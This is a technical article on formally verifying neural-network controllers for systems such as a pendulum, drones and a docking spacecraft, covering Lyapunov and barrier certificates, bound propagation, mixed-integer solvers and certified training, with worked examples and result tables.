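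The proofs, however, apply to the network that imitates the drone, not to the drone's equations. For the 12-variable drone, a closer imitation would have needed a network too large for the solver. When the experimenters simulated the original equations, V sometimes rose, although the drone reached its hovering position every time. The paper names scalability as its biggest challenge, since every extra unit adds a whole-number variable, which doubles the worst-case solving time. Three years later, Yang and colleagues verified their pendulum certificate by applying bound propagation to the pendulum's own equations.

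### Following the boundary of a ReLU barrier function

In continuous time, a barrier function's condition involves the gradient of h, and a ReLU network has no gradient at its kinks. Discrete time avoids this difficulty. Some earlier continuous-time verifiers assumed that the gradient existed there. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025; AAAI 2026) gives an exact condition that doesn't need this assumption.

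On each of its linear pieces, h(x) = w·x + b for some vector w and number b. Under mild assumptions about the set where h ≥ 0, only the pieces that share a full stretch of the boundary h = 0 matter. A piece that touches the boundary at a mere corner doesn't count. The set is forward invariant if and only if, on every piece that counts,

w · f(x) ≥ 0 at each boundary state x in the piece.

Here f(x) is the velocity of the closed loop, so the inequality means that the motion never points out of the set.

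The "only if" direction is new in practice, and it lets the method reject a bad h as well as approve a good one, because the set isn't forward invariant if the inequality fails anywhere. The program first finds one piece on the boundary by repeatedly halving the line between a state where h is positive and one where h is negative. It then moves from each piece to the neighbours that share a stretch of boundary with it, until it finds no new ones. If the boundary is connected, this finds every piece that needs checking. For linear dynamics, checking each piece then takes only a linear program. For nonlinear dynamics, a numerical optimiser looks for violations, and if there are none, dReal proves it.

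Across 24 networks on four systems, the method approved 17 and rejected 7. A competing exact method, which must check every combination of pieces that meet on the boundary, reached a result for 5 of them. But even the new method slows down quickly as the number of state variables grows. A network of 20 units for a system with six state variables took about 5,000 times as long as one of 32 units for a system with two.

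In discrete time, the condition must hold wherever h ≥ 0, not just on the boundary. But if the dynamics are piecewise linear, an ordinary mixed-integer program can check it exactly.

### Bounds instead of cases

Logical solvers and mixed-integer programs work in similar ways. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes Reluplex, a logical solver, as a form of branch-and-bound, in which the solver computes a bound and splits the problem in two where the bound is inconclusive. Both kinds of method split on the units of the network. α,β-CROWN, as used for control, splits the box of states instead, and computes bounds fast enough to check a very large number of pieces.

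A one-dimensional example shows what makes a bound good. Let V(x) = |x| and

g(x) = x − 0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x).

This is a longer way to write g(x) = x/2, but a program works only from the formula as written. It must prove that the drop D(x) = V(x) − V(g(x)) is positive for all x between 1 and 2. The smallest drop in that range is 0.5, at x = 1.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which replaces every number with a range. ReLU(x) lies between 1 and 2, and ReLU(−x) is 0. So g(x) lies between 1 − 1 = 0 and 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and V(g(x)) lies in the same range. Since V(x) is at least 1, the drop is at least 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which does not prove that V decreases. The bound is poor because it combines different values of x, using x = 1 in V(x) and ReLU(x) but x = 2 in the first term of g.

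Smaller pieces give tighter bounds. On a piece from a to a + w, where a is positive, the same calculation gives a lower bound of a/2 − w. The half from 1.5 to 2 gets 0.25, which is enough to prove the condition there. The half from 1 to 1.5 gets exactly 0, which isn't enough. Cutting that half in two gives bounds of 0.25 and 0.375, which completes the proof. Splitting the whole interval into quarters gives bounds of 0.25, 0.375, 0.5 and 0.625.

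Bound propagation avoids the cutting by carrying x along as a symbol. Between 1 and 2, x is positive, so the program can replace ReLU(x) by x and ReLU(−x) by 0. The ranges above also show that g(x) isn't negative, so V(g(x)) = g(x). Then

D(x) = x − (x − 0.5x) = 0.5x,

and the smallest value of 0.5x on the piece is 0.5. One pass gives the exact answer.

It isn't always exact, because a piece may contain states where a unit is on and others where it is off. If the unit's input z ranges from l to m across zero, the program encloses ReLU between two lines:

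αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ m(z − l)/(m − l).

The upper line is the top edge of the triangle from the mixed-integer program. The lower line can have any slope α from 0 to 1, and the verifier can tune α to get the best final bound.

For a large network, the program starts at the output and works backward. To find a lower bound, it replaces each unit with the unit's lower line if its coefficient is positive and its upper line if the coefficient is negative. It then writes each unit's input as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and repeats both steps until only the state variables remain. The result is a linear function that lies below the true one on the whole piece. Its minimum is at a corner, which the program can find from the signs of the coefficients. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient in ordinary training. To construct the lines, the program needs a range for each unit's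 input, which it can get by running the same procedure from that unit back to the state.

If the bound is inconclusive, the verifier cuts the piece in two and tries again. Cutting helps because straight lines fit a function better on a smaller piece, and because more units are then on or off throughout. Li and colleagues often prefer to cut the side with the largest product of its length and its coefficient in the linear bound, rather than the longest side. For example, if the bound is 5θ + 0.1ω on a piece 0.1 wide in θ and 1 wide in ω, the products are 0.5 and 0.1, so the verifier cuts the θ side even though the ω side is longer.

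The pieces don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of them at once. α,β-CROWN first runs a gradient search for a counterexample from many starting points, since a single state that violates the conditions is enough to disprove them. Then it tries one bound over the whole box. If both are inconclusive, it cuts the box into pieces and keeps searching for counterexamples as the pieces shrink. If it runs out of time, it returns "unknown".

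*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) compares bound propagation with dReal on identical networks, in continuous time. For one network with two layers of 64 units, bound propagation took 1.7 seconds and dReal took 635. For another, bound propagation took 5.8 seconds and dReal took 1,820. dReal ran out of time on two further networks. Bound propagation verified the larger of these, which had 512 units, in 145 seconds with 9,142 regions. The computer's graphics card was already old, so the advantage doesn't depend on special hardware.

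However, more units make each pass slower and its bounds looser, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

### Enclosing curved dynamics

Bound propagation can handle any operation that a program can enclose between two linear functions. Such operations include the sine in a pendulum's equations and the products in a drone's, such as thrust times the sine of the tilt.

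From 0 to π the sine curve bends downward. A straight line between two points of the curve therefore lies below it, and a tangent lies above it. For a pendulum leaning between 0 and 0.35 radians, this gives

0.9797θ ≤ sin θ ≤ θ.

The two lines are at most 0.0071 apart. In one step of 0.01 seconds, gravity changes the pendulum's speed by 0.0981 sin θ, so the gap between the lines makes the next speed uncertain by at most 0.0007 radians per second. The lines swap roles for negative angles. If the range includes both negative and positive angles, α,β-CROWN uses a tangent on each side.

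For a product xy, with x and y each between 0 and 1, the standard enclosure is

xy ≥ 0, xy ≥ x + y − 1, xy ≤ x, xy ≤ y.

At x = y = 0.5 the true product is 0.25, but these bounds only place it between 0 and 0.5. Halving both ranges cuts the largest error to a quarter of its previous size, so using smaller pieces tightens the bounds quickly here too.

The OVERT method encloses each curve between two chains of straight segments instead of two single lines. These chains are piecewise linear, so a mixed-integer solver can work with them. More segments fit the curve better but create more cases for the solver to check. Vertovec and colleagues instead linearize the dynamics at one point in each region and add a guaranteed bound on the error, which they compute from the second derivatives.

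An enclosure is a much safer basis for a proof than a network that imitates the dynamics, because the proof covers every function inside the enclosure, including the true f. A loose enclosure can only make the proof fail, whereas an inaccurate network can let it succeed even when the real system violates the conditions.

### Why the check is hardest near the equilibrium

Near the equilibrium the drop in V shrinks towards zero, so the bounds have to become tighter and tighter.

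In the one-dimensional example, interval arithmetic can verify a piece from a to a + w only if w is less than a/2, so the pieces have to shrink in proportion to their distance from zero. Covering the states from 0.001 to 1 takes at least 18 pieces, and no finite number reaches zero. Linear bounds don't help with a piece that has the equilibrium in its interior. On a piece from −w to w, the best lower bound they give on the drop is −w/2, which is negative however small w is, so shrinking the piece never verifies it.

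Cutting exactly at zero would solve the problem in this example, because each unit would then be either on or off throughout each half, and the bound would be exactly 0. A mixed-integer solver does the equivalent when it fixes its whole-number variables, which is how *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* could check the decrease condition right up to the equilibrium. Curved dynamics can't be cut into exactly linear pieces, so some small error always remains.

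dReal has the same trouble in another form. If a solver with tolerance δ searches the example for a state where V doesn't fall, the weakened formula is true wherever the drop x/2 is at most δ. With δ = 0.001, that includes every positive state up to 0.002. To be sure of the answer "unsat", the user has to leave out a ball around the equilibrium with a radius larger than 0.002.

Leaving out a small ball, and covering it with a quadratic certificate, works for bound propagation as well. Li and colleagues also show a quicker option, which is to allow a tiny violation everywhere. In their code example κ is 0.1 and the tolerance is 10⁻⁶, so the verifier proves

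V(g(x)) ≤ 0.9 V(x) + 10⁻⁶.

Along a trajectory that stays in the checked region, V then keeps shrinking until it is close to 10⁻⁵ or below, the level at which a tenth of V equals the tolerance. This now proves convergence only to a small set around the equilibrium, and the size of that set depends on V. If V(x) is at least 0.01 times the distance from the equilibrium, the state ends up within about 0.001 of it. If V is very flat near the equilibrium, the set can be much larger, so an engineer should convert the tolerance into a distance before relying on it.

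Barrier functions don't involve an equilibrium, but their margin can also fall to zero. For example, when the braking cart stands still exactly at the wall, h is zero before and after the step, so the condition holds with no margin. Vertovec and colleagues found that their verifier used the smallest regions where the margin, or h itself, was close to zero, and could use large regions elsewhere. Their slowest case, a network of 128 units, needed about 3 million regions and took 36 minutes.

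## How are controller and certificate trained so that the check succeeds?

When a verifier rejects a certificate, it often returns a state where the condition fails. Counterexample-guided training uses such states as training data:

1. Train the controller π and the certificate V on a set of sampled states.
2. Search the box for states that violate the condition.
3. If the search finds any, add them to the training set and go back to step 1.
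4. If it finds none, ask the verifier for a proof. If the verifier returns a counterexample instead, add that and go back to step 1.

Each update can change both π and V. For example, suppose the controller in the earlier linear system has one adjustable parameter k, so that (a, b) moves to (0.5a + (1 − k)b, 0.5b). The candidate certificate is V = a² + cb², where c is also adjustable. At k = 0 and c = 1, the state (0, 1) is a counterexample, because V rises from 1 to 1.25. The rise is (1 − k)² − 0.75c, and its derivatives are −2 with respect to k and −0.75 with respect to c. A gradient descent step of size 0.1 therefore raises k to 0.2 and c to 1.075. V now falls at that state, from 1.075 to about 0.91. If the step had changed only c, V would still have risen by about 0.19.

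Fixing the condition at one state can break it at another, so the choice of which states to keep in the training set matters. In *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, each update uses the newest counterexamples, a random selection of older samples, and every counterexample the exact verifier has returned so far. The random selection stops the set from growing without limit. It also covers the whole box, so that fixing violations in one region doesn't distort V in another.

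The loop also needs a good starting point. If the first controller lets the pendulum fall from most states, hardly any V can satisfy the condition, and counterexamples accumulate faster than training removes them. The paper therefore initialises π with either reinforcement learning or a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the standard linear controller for a linearised system. It then trains V alone before training both together.

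### An exact solver inside the loop

Several earlier methods used an exact solver to find every counterexample, which is slow. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* uses a gradient search to find most of them. The search starts at a random state, moves in the direction that increases the violation, and clips the result to the box.

For example, let V(x) = x² and g(x) = 0.5x + 0.6x³ on the box [−1, 1]. V increases only where |x| is above 0.913, so a random sample has about a 9% chance of being a violation. A gradient search finds a violation from any starting point with |x| above 0.668, which covers about a third of the box. From starting points closer to zero, it converges to the equilibrium, where the change in V is zero, and finds no violation. A few dozen starting points would almost certainly be enough to find a violation here, but a failed search doesn't prove that none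 exists.

The paper calls its mixed-integer solver only after a batch of such updates. To handle curved dynamics, it divides the box into subregions and bounds f above and below by linear functions in each. If the solver returns a state as a violation but that state satisfies the condition under the true dynamics, the bounds were too loose, and the algorithm divides that subregion further.

In one experiment, the solver replaced the gradient search throughout. On the pendulum, the running time rose from about 8 seconds to over 300, the average certified area fell from 61 to 42, and one run in five failed. The effect was worse on path tracking, where a vehicle has to follow a circle. The running time rose from under 15 seconds to over 550, and only one run in ten succeeded. This is probably because training benefits from many counterexamples, and the solver finds them slowly.

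With the gradient search, the paper also reported certificates for a cart-pole with four state variables, after at most 1.6 hours, and for a planar drone model called PVTOL with six, after 13 hours on average. The drone result was wrong. The program was supposed to leave out only the states near the equilibrium where all six variables are below 0.1 in absolute value, but Yang and colleagues found that it left out every state where any one variable was. With variables between −1 and 1, it should have left out a millionth of the state space, but it left out 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. With the corrected code, training no longer succeeded.

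Exact solvers are still in use inside the loop. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, keep the mixed-integer approach but choose a form of V that is easier to certify. They build a network G that stretches the distance between any two states by a factor between μ and ν, and set V(x) = ½|G(x) − G(0)|². It follows that

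½μ²|x|² ≤ V(x) ≤ ½ν²|x|².

V is therefore positive by construction, and its sublevel sets can't be very elongated, because each one contains a circle around the equilibrium and lies inside another circle ν/μ times as wide. Rounder sets help because they fill more of a square box.

On the pendulum, this V passed the solver's first check in all five runs, while an ordinary ReLU network needed 5.4 rounds on average. Its average certified area was 132, compared with 40 for the ordinary network and 60 for a quadratic V. The program then checked successive square rings around the box until one failed, which raised the average area to 821 without retraining.

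On path tracking, though, the structured network did worse than the quadratic: its average area was 24 after this expansion, and the quadratic's was 56. Both test systems have only two state variables, and the proofs leave out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

### Asking for less than the whole box

Early methods certified small regions because they required V to decrease over the whole box and then took the largest sublevel set inside it. In the earlier example, where each step shrinks the state by 10% on the square [−1, 1]², they certify only the unit disc and leave out 21% of the square.

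The share of the box that is lost grows quickly with the number of variables. In the same example, the ball fills only 8% of the box with six variables and 1.6% with eight.

Requiring a decrease over the whole box can be an even bigger problem, because each corner combines the worst values of all the variables. In Yang and colleagues' example of a drone flying in a vertical plane, the drone at some corners is 0.75 metres off target in both directions, tilted by 90 degrees and moving at 4 metres per second along both axes. When they trained with the old condition, gradient search always found violations, so there was nothing to verify.

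Their own condition applies only where V is below the threshold ρ. It certified larger regions for the pendulum and path-tracking systems, even with networks trained by the old method. Their verifier was also faster on the larger systems. It checked an existing cart-pole certificate in 129 seconds, while the mixed-integer solver took 448 seconds.

The certified region now depends on ρ, which has to change along with V during training. Yang and colleagues use gradient descent to estimate the smallest value of V on the edge of the box, and set ρ to γ times that value. If γ is above 1, the sublevel set can extend past the box, and the certified region can then include stretches of the box's edge.

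The penalty ReLU(V(z)/ρ − 1), which is used to expand the region to include chosen states z, uses the same ρ. Suppose V(z) = 3, the smallest value of V on the edge is 1, and γ = 2. Then ρ = 2 and the penalty is 3/2 − 1 = 0.5. Doubling V everywhere would also double ρ and leave the penalty unchanged, so training can reduce the penalty only by changing the shape of V.

Scattered states z can pull the region in conflicting directions, so Yang and colleagues first place them on a single level set of the LQR controller's quadratic Lyapunov function, and later choose states slightly outside the current region. They also start with a small box and enlarge it as training proceeds.

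This method finds all its counterexamples by gradient search on a GPU. It uses α,β-CROWN only after training, to search for the largest ρ it can certify. The search tries a value of ρ, raises or lowers it depending on the result, and then bisects the interval between the highest success and the lowest failure.

*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) later measured the resulting regions. The pendulum's box spans angles from −12 to 12 radians and speeds from −12 to 12 radians per second, an area of 576. The certificate of Yang and colleagues covers 239 of this (41%), and the one from *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* covers 53 (9%). The difference is smaller for path tracking, where they cover 18.3 and 14.4 out of 36.

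### Putting the verifier's bounds into the loss

The lidar drone of Yang and colleagues took 7.5 minutes to train and 8.9 hours to verify. Shi and colleagues argue that slow verification is a general weakness of counterexample-guided training, because the training reduces violations at individual states, while the verifier has to bound the violation over whole pieces of the box. A network with no violations can still produce loose bounds. Yang and colleagues had addressed this only indirectly, by penalizing the absolute values of the weights, which tends to make the networks change less steeply.

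The earlier example g(x) = x − 0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x) illustrates the problem if a weight w replaces both 0.5s. For any w between 0 and 2, V(x) = |x| falls at every state except zero, so there are no counterexamples and no reason to change w. But for w up to 1, interval arithmetic can verify a piece starting at a only if the piece is narrower than wa, so covering the states from 0.001 to 1 takes 18 pieces with w = 0.5 and 11 with w = 0.9.

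Certified training minimises the bound itself. On the piece from 1 to 2, interval arithmetic proves only that V falls by at least w − 1, so the loss is ReLU(1 − w), and training raises w. This works for real networks because bound propagation consists of ordinary operations such as matrix multiplication. A program can therefore differentiate the final bound with respect to the network's weights, as Li and colleagues point out in their tutorial.

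Let E(x) be the violation at a state, as Yang and colleagues measure it in their loss. For a piece P of the box, let Ē(P) be a guaranteed upper bound on E over the whole piece, and x_P the worst state that a gradient search finds in it. With n pieces, the loss is

L = (1/n) Σ [ReLU(Ē(P) + ε) + λ ReLU(E(x_P) + ε)] + L_region.

The small number ε sets a margin. The λ term helps training remove ordinary counterexamples quickly, so the remaining effort can go into the bounds.

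L_region prevents training from shrinking the certified region to almost nothing. The program draws random states from the box and computes the share with V below ρ. If that share is below a chosen target, the program penalises the states where V is too high. The targets were 60–90% for the pendulum and path tracking when the controller receives the full state, and 10% for most larger systems. Unlike the penalty of Yang and colleagues, this penalty needs no LQR solution to choose the states.

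### Splitting the hard pieces and keeping them

Shi and colleagues start with a coarse grid over the box and, after every pass through the data, halve each piece whose bound is still positive. A single bound over the whole box would be far too loose to train on, and a uniformly fine grid would waste effort on the easy parts. To halve a piece, they try a cut along each state variable and keep the one that gives the lowest loss. If a later update breaks the condition on a piece that had already passed, the program splits that piece too.

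For the planar drone with full state information, the number of pieces grew from 46,336 to 29 million. At the end of training, 95.6% of them passed without further splitting. α,β-CROWN then finished the proof by splitting the rest.

Shi and colleagues start the verifier from the pieces of the box used in training, whereas it would normally start from the whole box. This is just as rigorous, because the pieces cover the box and the verifier still has to prove that the conditions hold on each one.

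The table compares their results with those of Yang and colleagues. "Region" is an area when there are two variables and a volume when there are more, so these figures are comparable only within a row. "Reuse" means loading the training pieces.

| System | Variables | Region, counterexample-guided | Region, certified training | Check, counterexample-guided | Check, certified, no reuse | Check, certified, with reuse |
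|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 239 | 505 | 33 s | 12.4 s | 1.8 s |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 187 | 458 | 25 s | 12.0 s | 2.2 s |
| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | 6.26 | 12.2 | 94 s | 48.8 s | 5.3 s |
| Path tracking, wide steering | 2 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 39 s | 19.2 s | 3.0 s |
| Path tracking, narrow steering | 2 | 10.5 | 14.0 | 34 s | 17.2 s | 3.6 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | – | 1.35 | – | 68 s | 2.7 s |
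| PVTOL drone | 6 | – | 47.0 | – | 109 s | 16 s |
| Planar drone, full state | 6 | 3.29 | 54.4 | 1.1 h | 144 s | 49 s |
| Planar drone, lidar | 8 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.9 h | over 12 h | 0.8 h |

With full state information, checking the planar drone took 49 seconds instead of 1.1 hours, and the region became 16 times larger. Most of the speed-up came from the network itself, since the check took 144 seconds without reuse. With lidar, the check took 0.8 hours instead of 8.9, and the region became 164 times larger. This speed-up depended on reuse, because without it the verifier had not finished after 12 hours.

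The large volume ratios correspond to much smaller increases in width. A region with 164 times the volume in eight dimensions is about 1.9 times as wide in each direction, and one with 16 times the volume in six dimensions is about 1.6 times as wide. The full-state region fills only about 1% of its box.

Certified training moves some of the work from the final check into training. For the full-state drone, training time rose from 8 minutes to 1.5 hours, and the total time rose slightly, from 1.24 to 1.51 hours. For the lidar drone, the total time fell from 9 hours to 2.8. The method probably helps most when the check is the bottleneck or when someone wants a larger region. The tutorial by Li and colleagues reports a smaller speed-up, 5 times, for checking a planar drone, so the gain seems to depend a lot on which networks one compares.

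Another way to get tight bounds is to limit how sharply the network can bend. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses smooth networks with known limits on their second derivatives. On a piece of radius r, such a network differs from its tangent plane at the centre by at most half this limit times r².

### Finding a large region first

Counterexamples are better for repairing a controller that nearly works than for finding one. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) separate these two tasks in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*. Their method and all its results are for continuous time, though they compare it with discrete-time methods.

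The first stage looks for a large region of attraction. V ranges from 0 to 1, and training pushes it towards the solution of a Zubov equation, which reaches 1 exactly at the edge of the region. The current V therefore gives an estimate of that edge. The program uses gradient search to collect one batch of states inside the estimated region and another where V is close to 1. Without the first batch, the region could collapse towards the equilibrium, and the second is needed to make it grow. Random sampling can't provide this mix when there are many variables. For the cart-pole, the final region filled less than 1% of the training box, so nearly every random sample would have fallen outside.

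The box also grows during this stage. The program periodically simulates trajectories from inside the estimated region and extends the box to include the farthest states reached by those that converge. This leaves room for a drone that has to move away from its target before coming back.

To find the right value of V at a state, the two-stage method simulates as little as 0.01 seconds, adds up the cost over that time, and uses the network's own value at the state it has reached for the remaining cost. This makes each training step much faster than simulating until the system settles.

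The second stage is ordinary counterexample-guided training with gradient search. An extra penalty keeps V close to its earlier values at the equilibrium and on the edge of the box, so that small corrections don't undo the region found in the first stage.

Both stages were necessary on the cart-pole and the planar drone. With the first stage alone, simulated trajectories converged in every run, but gradient search still found violations. With counterexample-guided training alone, or with random sampling in the first stage, no run produced a controller that passed even the simulation test.

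The final check avoids the repeated runs that Yang and colleagues need to find ρ. It covers the states where V lies between a low and a high threshold. If the verifier finds a counterexample, it moves a threshold to exclude that state and continues. Narrowing this band only removes states to check, so what the verifier has already proved remains valid.

The strength of the evidence varies with the size of the system. α,β-CROWN proved the conditions for the systems with two state variables, in 3 to 4 seconds each, and for the cart-pole, in 21 hours. The cart-pole region had an average volume of 306, compared with 0.93 for the best discrete-time method.

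That comparison also showed how much the older methods depend on the random seed and on tuning. In five runs with different seeds, the method of Shi and colleagues succeeded once on the cart-pole and twice on the pendulum with a weak motor. The method of Yang and colleagues succeeded every time on the pendulum with a strong motor, but with an average area of 71, compared with 239 for their published model.

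For three systems with six variables, the two-stage method has no proof of convergence, only gradient searches that found no violations. This includes its most striking result, a planar-drone region about 150,000 times larger than that of the best earlier method, or about seven times as wide in each direction. For this drone, α,β-CROWN proved in 58 hours that a smaller set, where V is at most 0.2, is forward invariant. It checked only the thin band where V lies between 0.2 and 0.20001. Checking this band is enough in continuous time, but in discrete time a trajectory could jump over it in one step.

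For a drone in three dimensions with 12 state variables, longer gradient searches often still found violations after training. More than a million simulated trajectories all converged, which is encouraging but only statistical evidence.

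## What makes complex tasks hard, and how far does splitting them help?

A grid with 100 cells along each axis has 10⁴ cells for two state variables, 10⁸ for four, and 10¹² for six. At a million cells per second, a verifier would finish the first grid in a hundredth of a second and the last in about twelve days. Good verifiers avoid uniform grids. Shi and colleagues' certified training split the planar drone's six-dimensional box into 29 million pieces, about as many as in a grid with 17 or 18 cells per axis. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* warns that branch-and-bound can still become intractable as the number of variables grows. Li and colleagues, who developed the two-stage method, attribute much of the difficulty in higher dimensions to loose bounds.

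### Dimension is only part of it

In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) trained barrier functions for 13 continuous-time systems, none with a learned controller. The loss consists of guaranteed bounds, as in certified training, and here a loss of zero itself proves that the barrier function is valid. All ten runs on each system succeeded. One nonlinear system with nine state variables took 1.1 seconds on average, while another with two took 19 seconds.

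They also ran PRoTECT, a tool based on sums of squares, on linear systems with four, six and eight variables. It took 0.8, 7.7 and 67.8 seconds, so each two extra variables made it about nine times slower. The neural method took 0.5, 3.1 and 1.0 seconds on the same systems. But a third tool, FOSSIL, took only 0.1 seconds on the two-variable system that took the neural method 19 seconds, so how hard a system is depends a lot on the method.

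A larger certificate network can also make the task harder. For the four-variable linear system, a certificate with a single linear layer passed in every run and took 0.6 seconds. With two nonlinear layers of five units and the same settings, the average time rose to 99 seconds and only four runs in ten succeeded. But the linear certificate never worked for the two-variable system that took 19 seconds. Kranzlmüller and colleagues conclude that the network a system needs depends more on its dynamics than on its dimension. Complicated dynamics therefore make the task harder both because they are harder to enclose and because they call for a larger network.

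There is less evidence about higher dimensions than the number of papers suggests. Cao and colleagues collected 233 test problems from 15 papers and a public benchmark. Of the 29 with five or more state variables, only 7 were left after they removed duplicates, close variants and problems outside their scope. They argue that researchers have chosen test problems to suit their solvers, and they added 18 larger ones of their own.

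The goal can make a task harder even when the dynamics are simple. According to *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025), it is still challenging to find a controller that provably reaches a goal through an environment with many obstacles. The spacecraft study by Mandal and colleagues is a good case to examine because its dynamics are almost as simple as possible.

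### A spacecraft that has to dock slowly

A small spacecraft has to dock with a larger one, which stays at the origin of the coordinates. Its state consists of two positions, x and y, and two velocities, vₓ and v_y. It weighs 12 kg, and its thrusters can push with up to 1 newton along each axis. The equations are

dvₓ/dt = 2n v_y + 3n²x + Fₓ/12

dv_y/dt = −2n vₓ + F_y/12

where n = 0.001027 radians per second is the rate at which the target orbits. Solving them over one time step gives a next state that is linear in the present state and the thrust. At 10 metres from the target and 0.2 metres per second, the orbital terms are about 200 times smaller than the acceleration at full thrust, so the spacecraft moves almost as if it were in empty space.

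What makes the task awkward is a speed limit that depends on the distance d from the target:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 2nd.

The speed limit is 0.20 metres per second at the target and 0.22 at 10 metres away. Full thrust along one axis from rest breaks the limit in less than three seconds.

The verifier Marabou requires piecewise linear functions, but speed and distance are square roots of sums of squares. Mandal and colleagues therefore estimate a vector's length by projecting it onto many fixed directions and taking the largest result. This gives a lower bound on the true length, and dividing it by cos(π/k), where k is the number of directions, gives an upper bound. They use the upper bound for speed and the lower bound for distance, so the proof may treat some safe states as unsafe but never the reverse. With 400 directions, the two bounds differ by about 0.003%.

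They shrank the goal for the same reason. The original goal is a circle of radius 0.5 metres, and the proofs use a square inside it with sides of 0.7 metres.

Before any proof was attempted, controllers of several sizes were trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, and each was simulated from 4,000 random positions within 10 metres of the target along each axis.

| Units in each hidden layer | Runs within the speed limit | Runs that docked | Average steps |
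|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 100% | 10% | 1,821 |
| 8, 8 | 11% | 100% | 389 |
| 16, 16 | 30% | 100% | 50 |
| 32, 32 | 5% | 100% | 59 |
| 64, 64 | 100% | 100% | 55 |
| 64, 64, 64, 64 | 100% | 99% | 58 |
| 200, 200 | 92% | 100% | 51 |

Every network except the smallest docked almost every time. Safety doesn't improve steadily with size. The networks with 64 units per layer never broke the speed limit, but the one with 200 broke it in 8% of runs. If each row describes a single trained network, some of this variation may be due to chance. The smallest network was perfectly safe but usually failed to dock, so it is easy to achieve either safety or docking without the other.

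The controller used in the proofs has two hidden layers of 20 units, and the certificate has two of 30. The decrease condition contains the controller once and the certificate twice, so it has 160 ReLU units before counting the thrust and speed limits. The controller in the original benchmark alone had 512 units, in two layers of 256.

### Three attempts without a certificate

A companion paper by Mandal, Newell and colleagues, *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024), describes their other, failed attempts at the same task. These failures help to explain what makes the task hard.

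One attempt divided the state space into cells and used Marabou to find which cells the spacecraft could reach from each cell in one step. If no chain of cells forms a loop or leaves the grid, every trajectory must end at the goal. But loops kept appearing even with smaller cells. A link between two cells requires only one state in the first that leads to the second, so a loop of cells can exist even if no trajectory follows it. Slow states are especially difficult because a spacecraft drifting at a millimetre per second stays in the same cell for many steps, and near zero speed no cell is small enough to prevent this.

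Another attempt aimed to show that, from every state, either |x| + |y| or |vₓ| + |v_y| is lower after some number of steps k. Marabou proved this for positions up to 25 metres from the target along each axis and velocities up to 0.2 metres per second. The proof divided these states into 71 regions, with k between 1 and 12. Half the regions took less than two seconds each, but the slowest took 72 minutes, and the regions near the goal were the hardest.

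Even so, the result does not prove that docking will occur. The distance could fall while the speed rises, then the speed could fall while the distance rises, and this cycle could repeat forever. The paper leaves the rest of the proof to future work.

They also tried polar coordinates, in which the distance from the target is itself a state variable and needs no square root. But this made the equations of motion highly nonlinear, and the piecewise linear enclosures from OVERT were too complex to use. How nonlinear a system is therefore depends partly on the choice of coordinates.

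### Fixing the certificate where its value is known

The reach-while-avoid certificate from earlier requires V ≤ β at the starting states and V ≥ α at the unsafe states, and V must fall by at least ε at every step until the system reaches the goal. Mandal and colleagues set β = 1, α = 1.00001 and ε = 10⁻⁷. A plain network has to learn all these conditions, including a value above 1 at every state that breaks the speed limit.

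Their filtered certificate takes some of that work away from the network. The program sets V to −10 if the state is in the goal and to 1.2 if it is unsafe. For all other states, it uses the network's output, N(x). The condition on unsafe states then holds automatically, so training needs no samples for it and Marabou doesn't have to check it.

Since N can take any value inside the goal and the unsafe set, the decrease condition has to change. For every x that is neither in the goal nor unsafe and has N(x) ≤ β, Marabou now has to prove that

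g(x) is not unsafe, and either g(x) is in the goal or N(x) − N(g(x)) ≥ ε.

The earlier proof of safety and arrival still works, because every step from such a state is safe and, unless it enters the goal, lowers N by at least ε.

The exemption for that final step makes training easier. A network with random weights may well output V = 1.3 at some point inside the goal. If the spacecraft moves to that point from a state with V = 0.9, the controller has acted correctly, but the step violates a plain certificate's conditions, and training then changes both networks to remove the violation.

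The experiments compared the two kinds of certificate on a spacecraft that starts at rest, with x and y both between −a and a metres. Any position where x or y is more than a + 1 metres from zero counts as unsafe. For each a from 1 to 5, each kind of certificate had five attempts, and each attempt had 12 hours to pass every check.

The plain certificates succeeded once in 25 attempts, on the smallest square, after three hours. The filtered certificates succeeded in all five attempts on [−1, 1] and [−2, 2], in two of five on [−3, 3], and in none on the two larger squares. The successful filtered runs averaged 1.4 to 1.9 hours, depending on the square.

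### A chain of certificates

To go further out, Mandal and colleagues train several controllers, each with its own certificate. The first pair, π₀ and V₀, handles the innermost square and brings the spacecraft to the real goal. The next pair, π₁ and V₁, starts from a larger square, but it only has to bring the spacecraft to a state that V₀ already covers. In general, the goal for stage i consists of the real goal and every state with

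Vᵢ₋₁(x) ≤ β

that stage i − 1 doesn't count as unsafe. This is much larger than the docking square, so each new stage has a shorter route to certify.

The new stage uses the condition Vᵢ₋₁ ≤ β as its goal because a spacecraft arriving from further out is moving. This condition includes moving states, provided the earlier controller can bring the spacecraft safely from them to that controller's goal. The previous stage's starting square would not work as the new goal because it contains only states at rest.

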